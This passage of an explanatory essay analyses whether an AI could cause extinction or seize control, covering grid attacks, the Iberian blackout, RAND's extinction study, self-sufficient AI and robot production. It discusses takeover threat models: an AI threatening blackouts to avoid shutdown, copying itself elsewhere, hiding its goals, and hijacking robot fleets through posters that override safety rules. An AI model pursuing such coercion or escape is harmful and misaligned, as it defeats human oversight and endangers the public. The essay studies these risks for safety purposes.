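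The scenario helps estimate what would follow if an attack destroyed those generators. It is much weaker evidence of whether anyone could destroy them, because it assumes a successful attack in order to work out the losses. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Lloyd's Business Blackout* (2015) calls the attack improbable but technically possible. The attackers would have to go undiscovered for years, and their victims would have to have neglected a known danger. Some of those victims may have installed the protection since.

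The scenario could also be too mild, since the damage happens on one day. An attacker who stayed in the network and struck again during the repairs might keep the power off for longer. However, the scenario focused on insurance, and Canadian Underwriter's *Cyber attack on U.S. power grid reveals potentially catastrophic impact* (2015) reports that the attack could be a catastrophe for the insurance industry, which is far less severe than a catastrophe for civilisation.

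### The Iberian blackout

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their electricity at 12:33 on 28 April 2025, without any attack. Spain's grid operator ruled out cyberterrorism the next day, according to *Blackout in Spain*, a study of the emergency services. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, summarises its official investigation in *28 April 2025 Blackout*. Its panel of 49 experts found that many problems had combined, most of them to do with controlling voltage.

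Voltage on a power line tends to rise when the line carries less power. Generators can hold it down by absorbing reactive power, which moves back and forth on the grid without doing useful work. If the voltage gets too high, protective devices disconnect a generator to protect it from damage. It can then no longer hold the voltage down, so the voltage rises further and other generators disconnect. The slides for ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) show how quickly this happened.

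| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Generators producing 355 megawatts (MW) disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW disconnect in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | The Iberian grid falls out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | Alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

Eight seconds later the blackout was complete, according to Digital Substation, which puts the load Spain lost at 25,638 MW. The three groups of generators in the table had been producing only a small fraction of that:

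(355 + 727 + 928) ÷ 25,638 ≈ 8 percent

The grid's automatic defences worked as designed, but they disconnected some customers, which helps when there is too little power and doesn't lower a voltage that is too high. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, says these defences can't isolate an incident of this kind. Staff could have lowered the voltage by connecting more shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, but they had to switch the reactors by hand and ran out of time. About 58 percent of the reactors' capacity was in use when the collapse began.

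Some of the protective devices disconnected their generators, and together these disconnections helped to bring down the grid. Digital Substation reports that at least ten disconnections broke the applicable rules, in some cases because a device reacted instantly to a brief rise that the generator should have tolerated.

An attacker might therefore black out a whole country by disconnecting a small part of its generation. Grid operators plan for the loss of any single major component, and their calculations that morning had shown that the Iberian grid could survive such a loss. An attacker could disconnect several components at once, but couldn't count on a collapse, because the Iberian one took a combination of weaknesses that even the operators hadn't recognised. The attacker would need to know when the grid was close to its limit, or have enough access to keep trying.

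Recovery took much longer than the collapse. Engineers began with power stations that can start without outside electricity and built small grids, or "black-start islands", around them. Power Peak Digest reports that Spain had eight working islands by 15:30, although some first attempts had failed. Portugal's transmission system was fully back at 00:22, about 12 hours after the blackout, and Spain's at 04:00, after about 15½ hours. Red Eléctrica (2025) reports that it had restored 99.95 percent of demand by 07:00.

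Outside Spain and Portugal, the blackout caused a brief disturbance in a small part of south-west France and no significant disturbance elsewhere in Europe. Connections to France and Morocco then supplied power for the restart. A larger grid can spread a failure, but it can also let areas that still have electricity help restore it elsewhere. Argentina and Uruguay in 2019 and Chile in February 2025 also had nearly total blackouts without an attacker, and most customers in each country had power again by the next day.

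The authorities linked seven deaths in Spain to the blackout, but the true number was probably higher. García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, compared deaths in Spain over three days with the number normally expected. They estimated 147 extra deaths, with a plausible range from 35 fewer than normal to 330 more. The evidence was clearer for people aged 65 to 84, who had an estimated 94 extra deaths, with a range of 63 to 125. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* gives a similar total, about 160 beyond the official seven, and suggests delayed emergency care as one possible reason.

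Spain has nearly 49 million people, so 147 deaths is about 3 per million. A disaster that killed 1 percent of the population would be more than 3,000 times as deadly. We can't estimate the deaths from a month without power by multiplying the one-day figure, because during the blackout people still had food at home, hospitals had fuel for their generators, and everyone could expect the power to return.

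Nobody was trying to make the Iberian blackout worse. The power stations were mostly undamaged, and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* describes the day as mild and sunny. An attacker could choose a freezing night, destroy equipment before the collapse and cut the communications that engineers need for a restart. The Lloyd's scenario lasts for weeks mainly because the generators burn out. The Iberian blackout is good evidence that engineers can restart an intact grid within a day, but it is weak evidence about how quickly they could restart a damaged grid while an intruder still had access to its systems.

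A global catastrophe would require similar damage on several continents, whose grids are mostly not connected. An AI could attack them all at once over the internet, but it would have to succeed separately in each place against different equipment and staff. No published scenario or past blackout described here comes close to damage on that scale.

### RAND's attempt to find a way to extinction

Michael Vermeer's RAND team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. The team, which also included an engineer and a mathematician, then looked for a counterexample, considering only whether an AI could succeed and leaving aside whether it would try. Vermeer explains in Scientific American that they examined nuclear war, engineered diseases and climate change because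 people commonly consider these existential threats.

Their May 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, considers three ways AI could lead to nuclear war. A government could give it a part in launch decisions, it could deceive the people who make them, or it could take control of the weapons without permission. In the last case, they expected the AI to work through computer networks rather than physically. They still found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, because they thought some people would survive even if every warhead were launched. Having a body would not remove that limit. The Sociable quotes the report's findings at length in *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*.

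They could not determine whether engineered diseases were a likely route to extinction, but they didn't rule it out. An AI would need human helpers or capable robots, and it would have to find the communities that had isolated themselves. It would also have to keep running after the people who maintained its infrastructure had died.

The team had the most trouble with the climate scenario. Ordinary global warming would leave some places habitable, but factories can make greenhouse gases much more powerful than carbon dioxide. The team called the mass production of such gases "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but added that it was unclear what AI would contribute.

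That scenario would require hundreds of megatons of gas, though this is less than the mass of plastic that people make each year. An AI could not produce that much just by sending new commands to plants built to make something else. It would need suitable equipment, raw materials and workers for a long time, and it would have to hide the production from international monitoring.

The team concluded that human extinction was not plausible unless somebody deliberately sought it, and that even then they would have to overcome major constraints. Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly, perhaps without meaning to, build an AI that met all four of the team's requirements: the objective of causing extinction, control of key physical systems, persuasion, and independence from human maintainers. He still opposes shutting down AI development. He recommends having fewer nuclear weapons, restricting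 the dangerous gases, watching for pandemics and funding AI safety research.

The team also acknowledged that the methods could work together. A disease might not need to be as lethal if nuclear weapons then hit the surviving population centres, and a few scattered survivors might die in the next natural disaster. So the finding that each method would probably fail alone doesn't show that a combination would fail.

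### Does losing control come first?

Existential Risk Observatory complains that the RAND team gave no reason why a future AI would limit itself to those three methods. That is a fair criticism of any claim to have ruled out extinction, because three researchers may have missed the method that would work. But even a very clever AI would have to use physical means that exist, so critics would have a much stronger case if they could describe another method.

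Its main objection is that conquerors seldom win by killing everyone. After German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam in 1940, a country of 9 million surrendered:

1,150 ÷ 9,000,000 ≈ 0.013 percent

On this view, an AI needs only to break people's ability or will to resist, and extinction could follow at leisure.

This is a good objection to measuring safety by whether anyone survives. A few thousand people hiding in the mountains would be no threat to whoever had taken over the rest of the world. Existential Risk Observatory also points out that RAND considered deception and unauthorised control of nuclear weapons to be serious risks, if not extinction risks.

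The Rotterdam example is weaker, because the Germans already had an army in the Netherlands and could bomb another city the next day. German bombing killed more than 40,000 civilians in Britain in 1940 and 1941, a larger share of the national population than the Rotterdam bombing killed, but Germany had no army there to enforce its demands, and Britain did not surrender. An AI that blacked out a country from a distant server would be in a similar position, so the comparison suggests taking control may require a considerable physical foothold.

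"Loss of control" can also mean several things. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, use the term for situations where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. People might recover from such an incident within days by shutting the system down. An AI could take its time pursuing human extinction only if people had lost control permanently.

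The objection therefore changes the order of events more than it reduces what the AI would need. The AI would not have to kill everyone quickly or in secret, and people could keep maintaining its machines in the meantime. But to gain lasting control, it would still have to persuade or force many people to obey, and it would have to prevent the rest from switching it off.

Current systems don't seem able to do this. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, they can't make humanity lose control. It adds that AI would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut it down. Only one of those abilities concerns access to the physical world, so robots would not make up for a lack of the others.

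### What an AI could gain by controlling machinery

A government that wants to conquer a country usually prefers to capture its power stations intact. RAND wrote an exercise in which an AI controls robots, drones, and the systems that run water and power supplies. Such an AI could use the machinery to pressure people without wrecking any of it.

An AI could stop people from using their own equipment, as attackers in Poland and Minnesota did by changing passwords. It might cut off communications or electricity for the people trying to shut it down, which could give it a few hours to copy itself elsewhere. But the owners can send engineers to replace a controller or disconnect it from the network, so these attacks would mainly cause delays.

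Coercion could last longer, if the AI threatened to cause a blackout unless people did what it wanted. But it would have to prove that the threat was real. If it caused a small blackout as a demonstration, engineers would look for the route it had used and close it. An AI with hundreds of separate routes could lose one and still carry out its threat. For the coercion to work, people would also have to believe that the AI would leave them alone if they complied, even though it would still have its access and could make another demand the next day.

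A threat to cut off electricity if the AI is shut down is easier to make, because people can comply just by carrying on as they are. It would work best if nobody knew how many systems the AI could reach. A government might then hesitate to shut the AI down even if the threat was a bluff.

An AI might not need to threaten anybody if people already relied on it to run the grid. Power station workers have bargaining power without owning or damaging the station, because other people need them to keep working. An AI that had run a grid well for ten years could have similar power, especially if the staff had forgotten how to do the job. The Iberian blackout gives operators a good reason to automate, since people were too slow to connect the reactors by hand. But automating that work doesn't require handing control to a general-purpose AI. ENTSO-E says existing technology could carry out its recommendations.

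People would have bargaining power too, as long as they could cut off electricity to the AI's servers. A long blackout might hurt the AI more than it hurt them. Controlling infrastructure also works better for stopping people from acting than for getting skilled work out of them. An AI could threaten a city's water supply to get a chip factory built, but it would then have to keep thousands of frightened engineers working carefully for years.

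## What would an AI need before it could do without people?

An AI that outlived its human engineers would need machines to generate its electricity, replace its chips and repair one another, and it would have to know how to run them. No current system comes close. Ajeya Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not reach this point within ten years, whereas Timothy B. Lee's median estimate is fifty years. Much of their disagreement is about how long it would take to automate the last few human jobs.

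### Would killing everyone be suicide?

The case that AI depends on people begins with hardware. An AI that killed all the people who make its chips and run its power stations would soon stop running. According to AI Impacts, graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, last about five to seven years, and the power stations that supply them need crews and spare parts long before then. New GPUs come from one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, with steps scattered around the world and only a few key companies at each. Much of the skill isn't written down. Engineers learn it by working alongside other engineers, and rival organisations have struggled to copy it.

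AI Impacts argues that even an AI clever enough to work out all these jobs for itself couldn't be confident of its ability until it had tried them, so if it killed everyone first, its future would depend on skills it had never used. Good robot hands wouldn't be enough either, since most humans have good hands but couldn't run a chip factory.

An AI could practise beforehand, but AI Impacts thinks people would be much more likely to notice. A clever AI may be able to hide its goals, but a chip factory or a private power grid is hard to hide. This objection applies only to secret practice. If chip makers used an AI to run their factories, it would get all the practice it needed with their approval and without raising suspicion.

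An AI could instead force or persuade skilled people to keep working until it had learned their jobs. This would require all the relevant people to cooperate, which AI Impacts thinks would be much harder than winning over a small group the AI had chosen.

### Getting by for a while

One reader of the AI Impacts post objected that it never looks at the problem from the AI's side and so misses obvious partial solutions. Readers of the copy on the forum LessWrong, *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI means "transformative AI"), suggested that the AI might spare a fraction of the population to do the essential jobs, or find a much simpler way to make chips. They also suggested it might inherit enough automated industry to keep going for years while it learned to repair and expand that industry.

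Simple arithmetic gives the last idea some support. Suppose the AI needs only a tenth of the chips it inherits and stores the rest, and a chip lasts six years in use:

6 years × 10 = 60 years

Stored chips deteriorate too, and the equipment around them would fail, so 60 years is an overestimate. But making new chips seems less urgent than securing electricity, because a conventional power station would probably stop within days or weeks if nobody delivered fuel or fixed faults. The AI would need something like a large solar farm with batteries, and robots that could clean the panels and replace broken parts. No robots can run such a site alone today, but running one would be a far smaller job than running an industrial economy.

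The dependence argument gives strong reason to doubt that an AI would kill everyone next week, but it is weaker if the AI spends ten years preparing. It also assumes that the AI knows it needs people. One LessWrong reader imagines a weaker system that plays the part of an evil AI without thinking through the consequences. It causes a catastrophe and discovers only when it needs maintenance that nobody is left to do it.

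### Self-sufficient AI

Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, proposed that forecasters try to predict when AI will become self-sufficient, meaning able to keep copying itself if every human died. The system includes the chips, factories, power supply and robots behind the AIs, and it must be able to copy itself indefinitely, so running on old chips for 60 years isn't enough. According to Planned Obsolescence, robots would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch those into chips, and build the data centres and power stations to run them. When a raw material became scarce, the AIs would have to find another source or a substitute.

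Whether an AI is self-sufficient depends on what people have built as well as on what AIs can do. An AI that could run a mine through robots isn't self-sufficient if humans still dig the ore. Cotra expects the gap between what AIs could do and what they are used for to close quickly, because AI companies and chip makers would race to automate their own work. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years.

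In a later post, Planned Obsolescence divides automation into three thresholds. Today, removing all the people from any major industry would stop its output entirely. An industry reaches "adequacy" when the machines could produce something without people, however slowly and badly. It reaches "parity" when removing the AIs would slow progress more than removing the people would, and "supremacy" when removing the people would speed it up. Chess has already reached supremacy, since a human partner only slows a chess program down. Self-sufficiency requires little more than adequacy across everything that goes into producing AI. An AI might therefore be able to survive without people even when killing them would still eliminate most of its output.

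In *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, Yamakawa (2024) tried to list the technologies an AI would need to do without people, and counted 21. Some are easy to forget, such as diagnosing faults, keeping spare parts in stock, and protecting equipment from weather and animals. He concluded that complete independence could take more than a century at current levels of technology. That estimate deserves little weight, because he got the difficulty ratings by asking chatbots.

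Cotra and Lee debated the question in the magazine Asterisk in June 2026. Cotra thought the chance of self-sufficient AI within 10 years was better than even, while Lee thought the chance within 20 years was less than 10 percent. His median estimate was 50 years, and he thought there was a 10 or 20 percent chance that it would never happen.

Lee is cautious because he has watched robots fail to spread. Six years earlier he had visited a university where small wheeled robots delivered lunch, and had written that they seemed about to be everywhere. They worked well and needed no obvious breakthrough, but they still aren't everywhere. He suspects that reliability, repairs and thin profits got in the way. This is a fair warning against judging robots by a good demonstration. It applies less to chip factories, where Clara Collier, who chaired the debate, pointed out that the financial reasons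 to automate are much stronger than for delivering lunch.

### Hands

Cotra suspects that humanoid robots are of little use today mainly because the AI controlling them isn't good enough. If so, better AI could suddenly make existing bodies useful. Lee thinks the bodies are also far from adequate, and that hands are among the worst parts. A robot can dance because dancing is largely a matter of physics. But picking something up without crushing it requires exactly the right force, which people judge with the help of the many touch sensors in their hands.

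Rodney Brooks, who has built robots for decades, makes the most detailed case against humanoid robots in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. He describes how companies hope to teach humanoids manual skills by showing them videos of people at work. A video records how the hands move but not how hard they press or what they feel. Some developers have people operate the robots remotely instead, but the operators can feel very little of what the robot touches. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who estimates from videos that robots trained this way are accurate to about one to three centimetres, which is enough to fold a towel. Holson has also proposed harder tests that any eight-year-old could pass, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out or cleaning peanut butter off one's own hand.

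Durability is a problem too. The most common robot hand is still a pair of parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the 1960s. According to Brooks, nobody has made jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for industrial work. He calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to match people at manual work within decades. His company sells wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investors, but he has also sold thousands of humanoids.

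A robot may not need hands as capable as a person's, however. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that amputees have farmed and welded with split-hook prostheses, two rigid fingers on a cable with no sense of touch. A crude gripper can do a lot if a good enough mind controls it. But an amputee also has the rest of a human body, and often a second hand, so the example doesn't show that two hooks and a camera would be enough for every task.

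Equipment could also be redesigned to suit the robots. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if the world's equipment had bigger knobs. But at first, people would have to do most of the redesigning, in factories built for human fingers.

### Repair

Lee is at least as worried about how often robots break. He describes a robot that works for a week before a motor in its elbow wears out and it has to go back to the factory. A human body can work for decades in all sorts of conditions, and a cut finger heals by itself.

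Binder's own example shows how much this matters. He supposes that a $30,000 robot works around the clock and replaces one worker at a time who costs $30 an hour. It would save $30 × 24 × 7 = $5,040 a week:

$30,000 ÷ $5,040 per week ≈ 6 weeks to pay for itself

If a robot's elbow fails after one week and repairs cost nearly as much as a new robot, the owner loses about $25,000, whereas a robot that lasts a year saves more than eight times its price. Durability could therefore determine whether people buy a few thousand robots or many millions. An AI could ignore profit if it had to, but it would still need robots that did more work than it took to replace them.

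### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

In Lee's thought experiment, every worker in the semiconductor industry disappears, but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know details such as which setting prevents a particular fault in a particular machine, and an AI might have to rediscover all of them.

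Cotra gives two answers. Training AI on what those workers do would be profitable, so much of their knowledge might already be in the machines by the time the workers vanished. Future AIs may also learn much faster, so one facing an unfamiliar job could read the textbooks, do it badly at first and improve by trial and error.

The first answer is persuasive for chip factories, since AI companies already want more chips than the factories can make. It's less persuasive for their thousands of suppliers. A small firm that makes one kind of valve may have little reason to train an AI in the quirks of its machines, but the chip factory may not run without the valve. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over such jobs at about the same time, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing together.

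The second answer may well be right eventually. A LessWrong reader doubts there is any human knowledge that a future AI couldn't recover if it could perceive and handle things as well as people do. But recovering that knowledge would take time, and the machines would keep wearing out meanwhile. An AI with a large stock of spare chips could spend years on trial and error, unless its power station was failing.

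### How many robots are there?

Millions of robots are already in use, but very few resemble a human worker. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated robot production in 2025 and how long production of each kind was taking to double.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | About 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | About 81,000 | 10 months |
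| Robotic arms | About 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Drones | About 16 million | About 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | About 33 million | About 3.5 years |

If a robotic arm lasts ten years, around five million are probably in use. They are strong and precise, but most stay in one place while people bring them parts and repair them.

Counts of humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026 vary widely. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) reports 19,100, up from 5,100 a year earlier. The research firm Counterpoint counted over 22,000 and expects more than 50,000 for the year, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026). A Chinese industry alliance claims over 30,000 for Chinese companies alone, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026).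 Another Chinese industry body puts the figure above 40,000, according to Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026).

Different definitions may explain some of the gap. Agibot, the market leader, counts wheeled robots with a human-like upper body, which its rival Unitree says aren't humanoids. In every count, the numbers are small and rising fast.

Most of these robots don't do physical work that an AI would need. *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) cites Counterpoint data showing that 33.6 percent go into entertainment and 27 percent into research and gathering training data. Manufacturing accounts for 12.8 percent, or about 2,800 robots in half a year. The firm behind WAM's figures says that industrial and commercial uses make up over 70 percent, but "commercial" could include entertainment, such as dancing at trade fairs.

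Lee said he would take a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots as a sign that he was wrong, even if they weren't very good. The number is rising, but he would also want to see them become cheap and easy to repair, which shipment counts don't measure.

### From ten thousand to a hundred million

Cotra asked Lee whether it would be right to extrapolate if robot bodies were good enough and production doubled every year. Suppose factories make 10,000 robots in the first year and double their output each year after that. The total made by the end of year *n* is:

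10,000 × (2ⁿ − 1)

The total number of robots built passes 10 million in year 10 and 100 million in year 14. But many of these will have broken, and the AI needs working ones. If each robot lasts exactly one year, the working fleet is about one year's output, and if each lasts a week, it is about a fifty-second of that.

| Year | Made that year | Total made | Working fleet, if each lasts a year | Working fleet, if each lasts a week |
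|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | About 190 |
| 10 | 5.1 million | 10.2 million | 5.1 million | 98,000 |
| 14 | 82 million | 164 million | 82 million | 1.6 million |
| 15 | 164 million | 328 million | 164 million | 3.2 million |
| 20 | 5.2 billion | 10.5 billion | 5.2 billion | 101 million |

The fleet reaches 100 million robots in year 15 if each robot lasts a year, and in year 20 if each lasts a week. But if they last only a week, factories would have to make more than five billion a year to keep 100 million working, which is hard to believe. So Lee's worry about repair is better seen as a reason the doubling would stop than as a reason it would take five years longer.

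The calculation also ignores the supply of parts. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers, which are gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world's current supply of the scarcest types would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if nobody else used any. Production in the table passes that in year 7. Suppliers can expand, but dexterous hands need many more small motors and gears, so solving the hand problem could make the shortage worse.

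Growth in the number of robots also depends on factories and buyers. A new robot factory takes 6 to 9 months to build in China at best, and more than two years in most Western countries. Denain and Rivière think the six-month doubling time for humanoids is probably not a reliable trend, because growth started from a tiny number and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing.

Other omissions make the growth in the table too slow. If production in 2026 is 50,000, the table's first two years are already over. A sudden leap in what robots could do would also attract enormous investment. If that leap happened at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. They assume humans run the factories, so production might grow faster still once robots could help build robots.

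### An industrial explosion

In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill call that possibility an "industrial explosion". Both are researchers at Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI. They describe three phases: AIs first direct human workers, then robots and automated factories make more of themselves without human labour, and finally machines build things atom by atom. They think the case for self-reinforcing growth is stronger for physical industry than for software. They also discuss the case for an industrial economy that doubles every week, and the limits that natural resources would set.

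Binder estimates slower growth, and his estimate is easier to check. He uses the American government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. Making more aluminium, for example, takes more electricity, ore and machinery, and producing each of those takes other inputs. Binder replaces the human workers in the tables with robots and computer chips, then calculates how fast the whole system could grow if it put all its output into expanding.

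Suppose an automated economy starts the year with machines and factories worth $100 billion. After replacing whatever wears out, it can make another $100 billion worth by the end of the year. If it keeps them all for production, it doubles in a year. If it spends half its output on people, it grows by 50 percent a year instead:

log 2 ÷ log 1.5 ≈ 1.7 years, or about 20 months

Binder's results are similar, at roughly a year if the economy reinvests everything and 20 months if it reinvests half. Growth would be slower at first, because today's economy has few robots and too few of the machine tools that make them. The first doubling of electricity generation would take about four years.

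All this assumes an AI that can do any human job, and Binder says current systems aren't close. His tables can therefore be used to estimate how fast an automated economy could grow once robots could do everything, but not when they will. The tables record only purchases, so they also can't show whether a robot would know the trick that kept a particular furnace running in 2017.

Binder doesn't think a few jobs that only humans could do would prevent an industrial explosion. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers from the other jobs could move to that one, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. That may be right about growth, but the economy would still need people as much as ever, because everything would stop if they didn't do that task. An industrial explosion could therefore make AI systems enormously powerful while leaving them unable to survive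 without humans. Lee expects something similar on a smaller scale, with specialised machines doing 95 to 99 percent of a job and a person doing the rest.

### Microscopic machines

AI might also become self-sufficient without humanoids. In the debate, Cotra imagines superintelligent AIs directing people and robots in laboratory research to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. In her January post, she suggests that AIs might eventually run inside bacteria-like machines that could reproduce within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. Such machines wouldn't need quartz mines or chip factories.

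Very small things can copy themselves, as bacteria do, but no one has shown that they could do the work of a data centre. Lee thinks a sufficiently clever AI would probably find a technology that could, though it might take decades. Kevin Kelly's objection to pure thinking also applies, since the AI would still have to test its designs. Cotra says it is hard to show that the chance of this route is very low, which is a reason not to dismiss it but not a basis for predicting when it might happen.

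*One does not simply replace the humans* argues that people would notice an AI building replacements for the human workforce before it had enough of them. One reply is that small machines might be easier to hide, and microscopic ones could spread too widely for anyone to destroy them all, even if people noticed early. That only helps an AI that already has the machines, because people might still discover the research needed to build them.

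### Taking over robots that people have built

An AI wouldn't have to build a robot workforce if it could seize one. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a RAND paper by Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), describes robots as possibly "a software update away" from hostile use. It concludes that the most dangerous robots would be able to move freely, handle objects skilfully and carry enough computing power to run an advanced AI on board. Such a robot might keep working for the attacker after its owner cut the network connection. If many robots shared a flaw, an attacker could seize them all at once.

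Researchers have already found similar weaknesses. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson describe real-world trials in which text on posters and bags could override a robot's safety rules, in different light and from different distances and angles. The robot's AI reads whatever its camera sees, so it may treat a sign as an instruction. They add that safety training based on text carries over poorly to images. Stopping a fleet could also be slow, because somebody might have to visit many warehouses, hospitals and homes. A permanent network connection would make it easier to switch the robots off remotely, but attackers could also use it to break in.

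Today's robots would be of limited use to a hijacker. A robot vacuum cleaner can't do much harm, and an arm bolted to a factory floor can only damage what is within reach. Drones and driverless vehicles are more dangerous. In the RAND paper's most detailed scenario, hijacked machines attack fuel tanks around a major port and block the roads that emergency crews need. That would be a national disaster, but it wouldn't help the AI run a power station. The robots would also need charging, and their owners could turn off the electricity.

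Hijacking matters much more for self-sufficiency if people build 100 million capable robots for their own purposes. An AI could then skip everything in the table above and wait for an opportunity to hijack them. By then, according to the RAND paper, few people might still be trained to repair infrastructure, because robots would have been doing that work.

The paper suggests that robots receive software updates only through a cable at an authorised charging station, and accept wireless commands only from authorised people. It also suggests that makers limit a robot's speed and strength, or build it for one task. The paper acknowledges that most such restrictions would also make robots less useful. Requiring a cable wouldn't protect against an update that the manufacturer had approved, and manufacturers may soon have AI writing much of their software.

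### Taking over while people still do the work

An AI could still need people for physical work long after it had stopped needing them to think. Lee thinks an AI might be able to run a society by directing people through earpieces a decade or more before robots could do everything at a reasonable cost. Cotra asked whether a thousand unskilled people might be enough, alongside millions of robots. Lee thought it would take far more, perhaps tens of millions, because the jobs robots couldn't do are spread all over the world. For example, getting ore from a mine in Chile would require someone at the mine.

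Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems, and she would like someone to measure the number and track how it falls. An AI that needed millions of people would have to control something like a country, but one that needed only hundreds might manage with people who joined it willingly or whom it could threaten. Keeping them working for years would be much harder than hiring people for single tasks, but far easier than running a country.

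*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes an AI that takes over a country, builds its robots there, and only then kills everyone. RAND lists independence from human maintainers as one of four requirements for extinction, but in this scenario it is among the last things the AI acquires.

That order fits Cotra's view that a takeover could come before self-sufficiency. The AIs' need for workers would give people some bargaining power, but perhaps not enough. Plantation owners depended completely on the people they enslaved and still held power over them for generations. The AIs could also force people to build the robots that would replace human workers.

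She therefore warns against waiting for a self-sufficient AI before putting safeguards in place. An AI that tried to take over sooner would have to make itself less dependent on people, and she suggests watching for signs of that.
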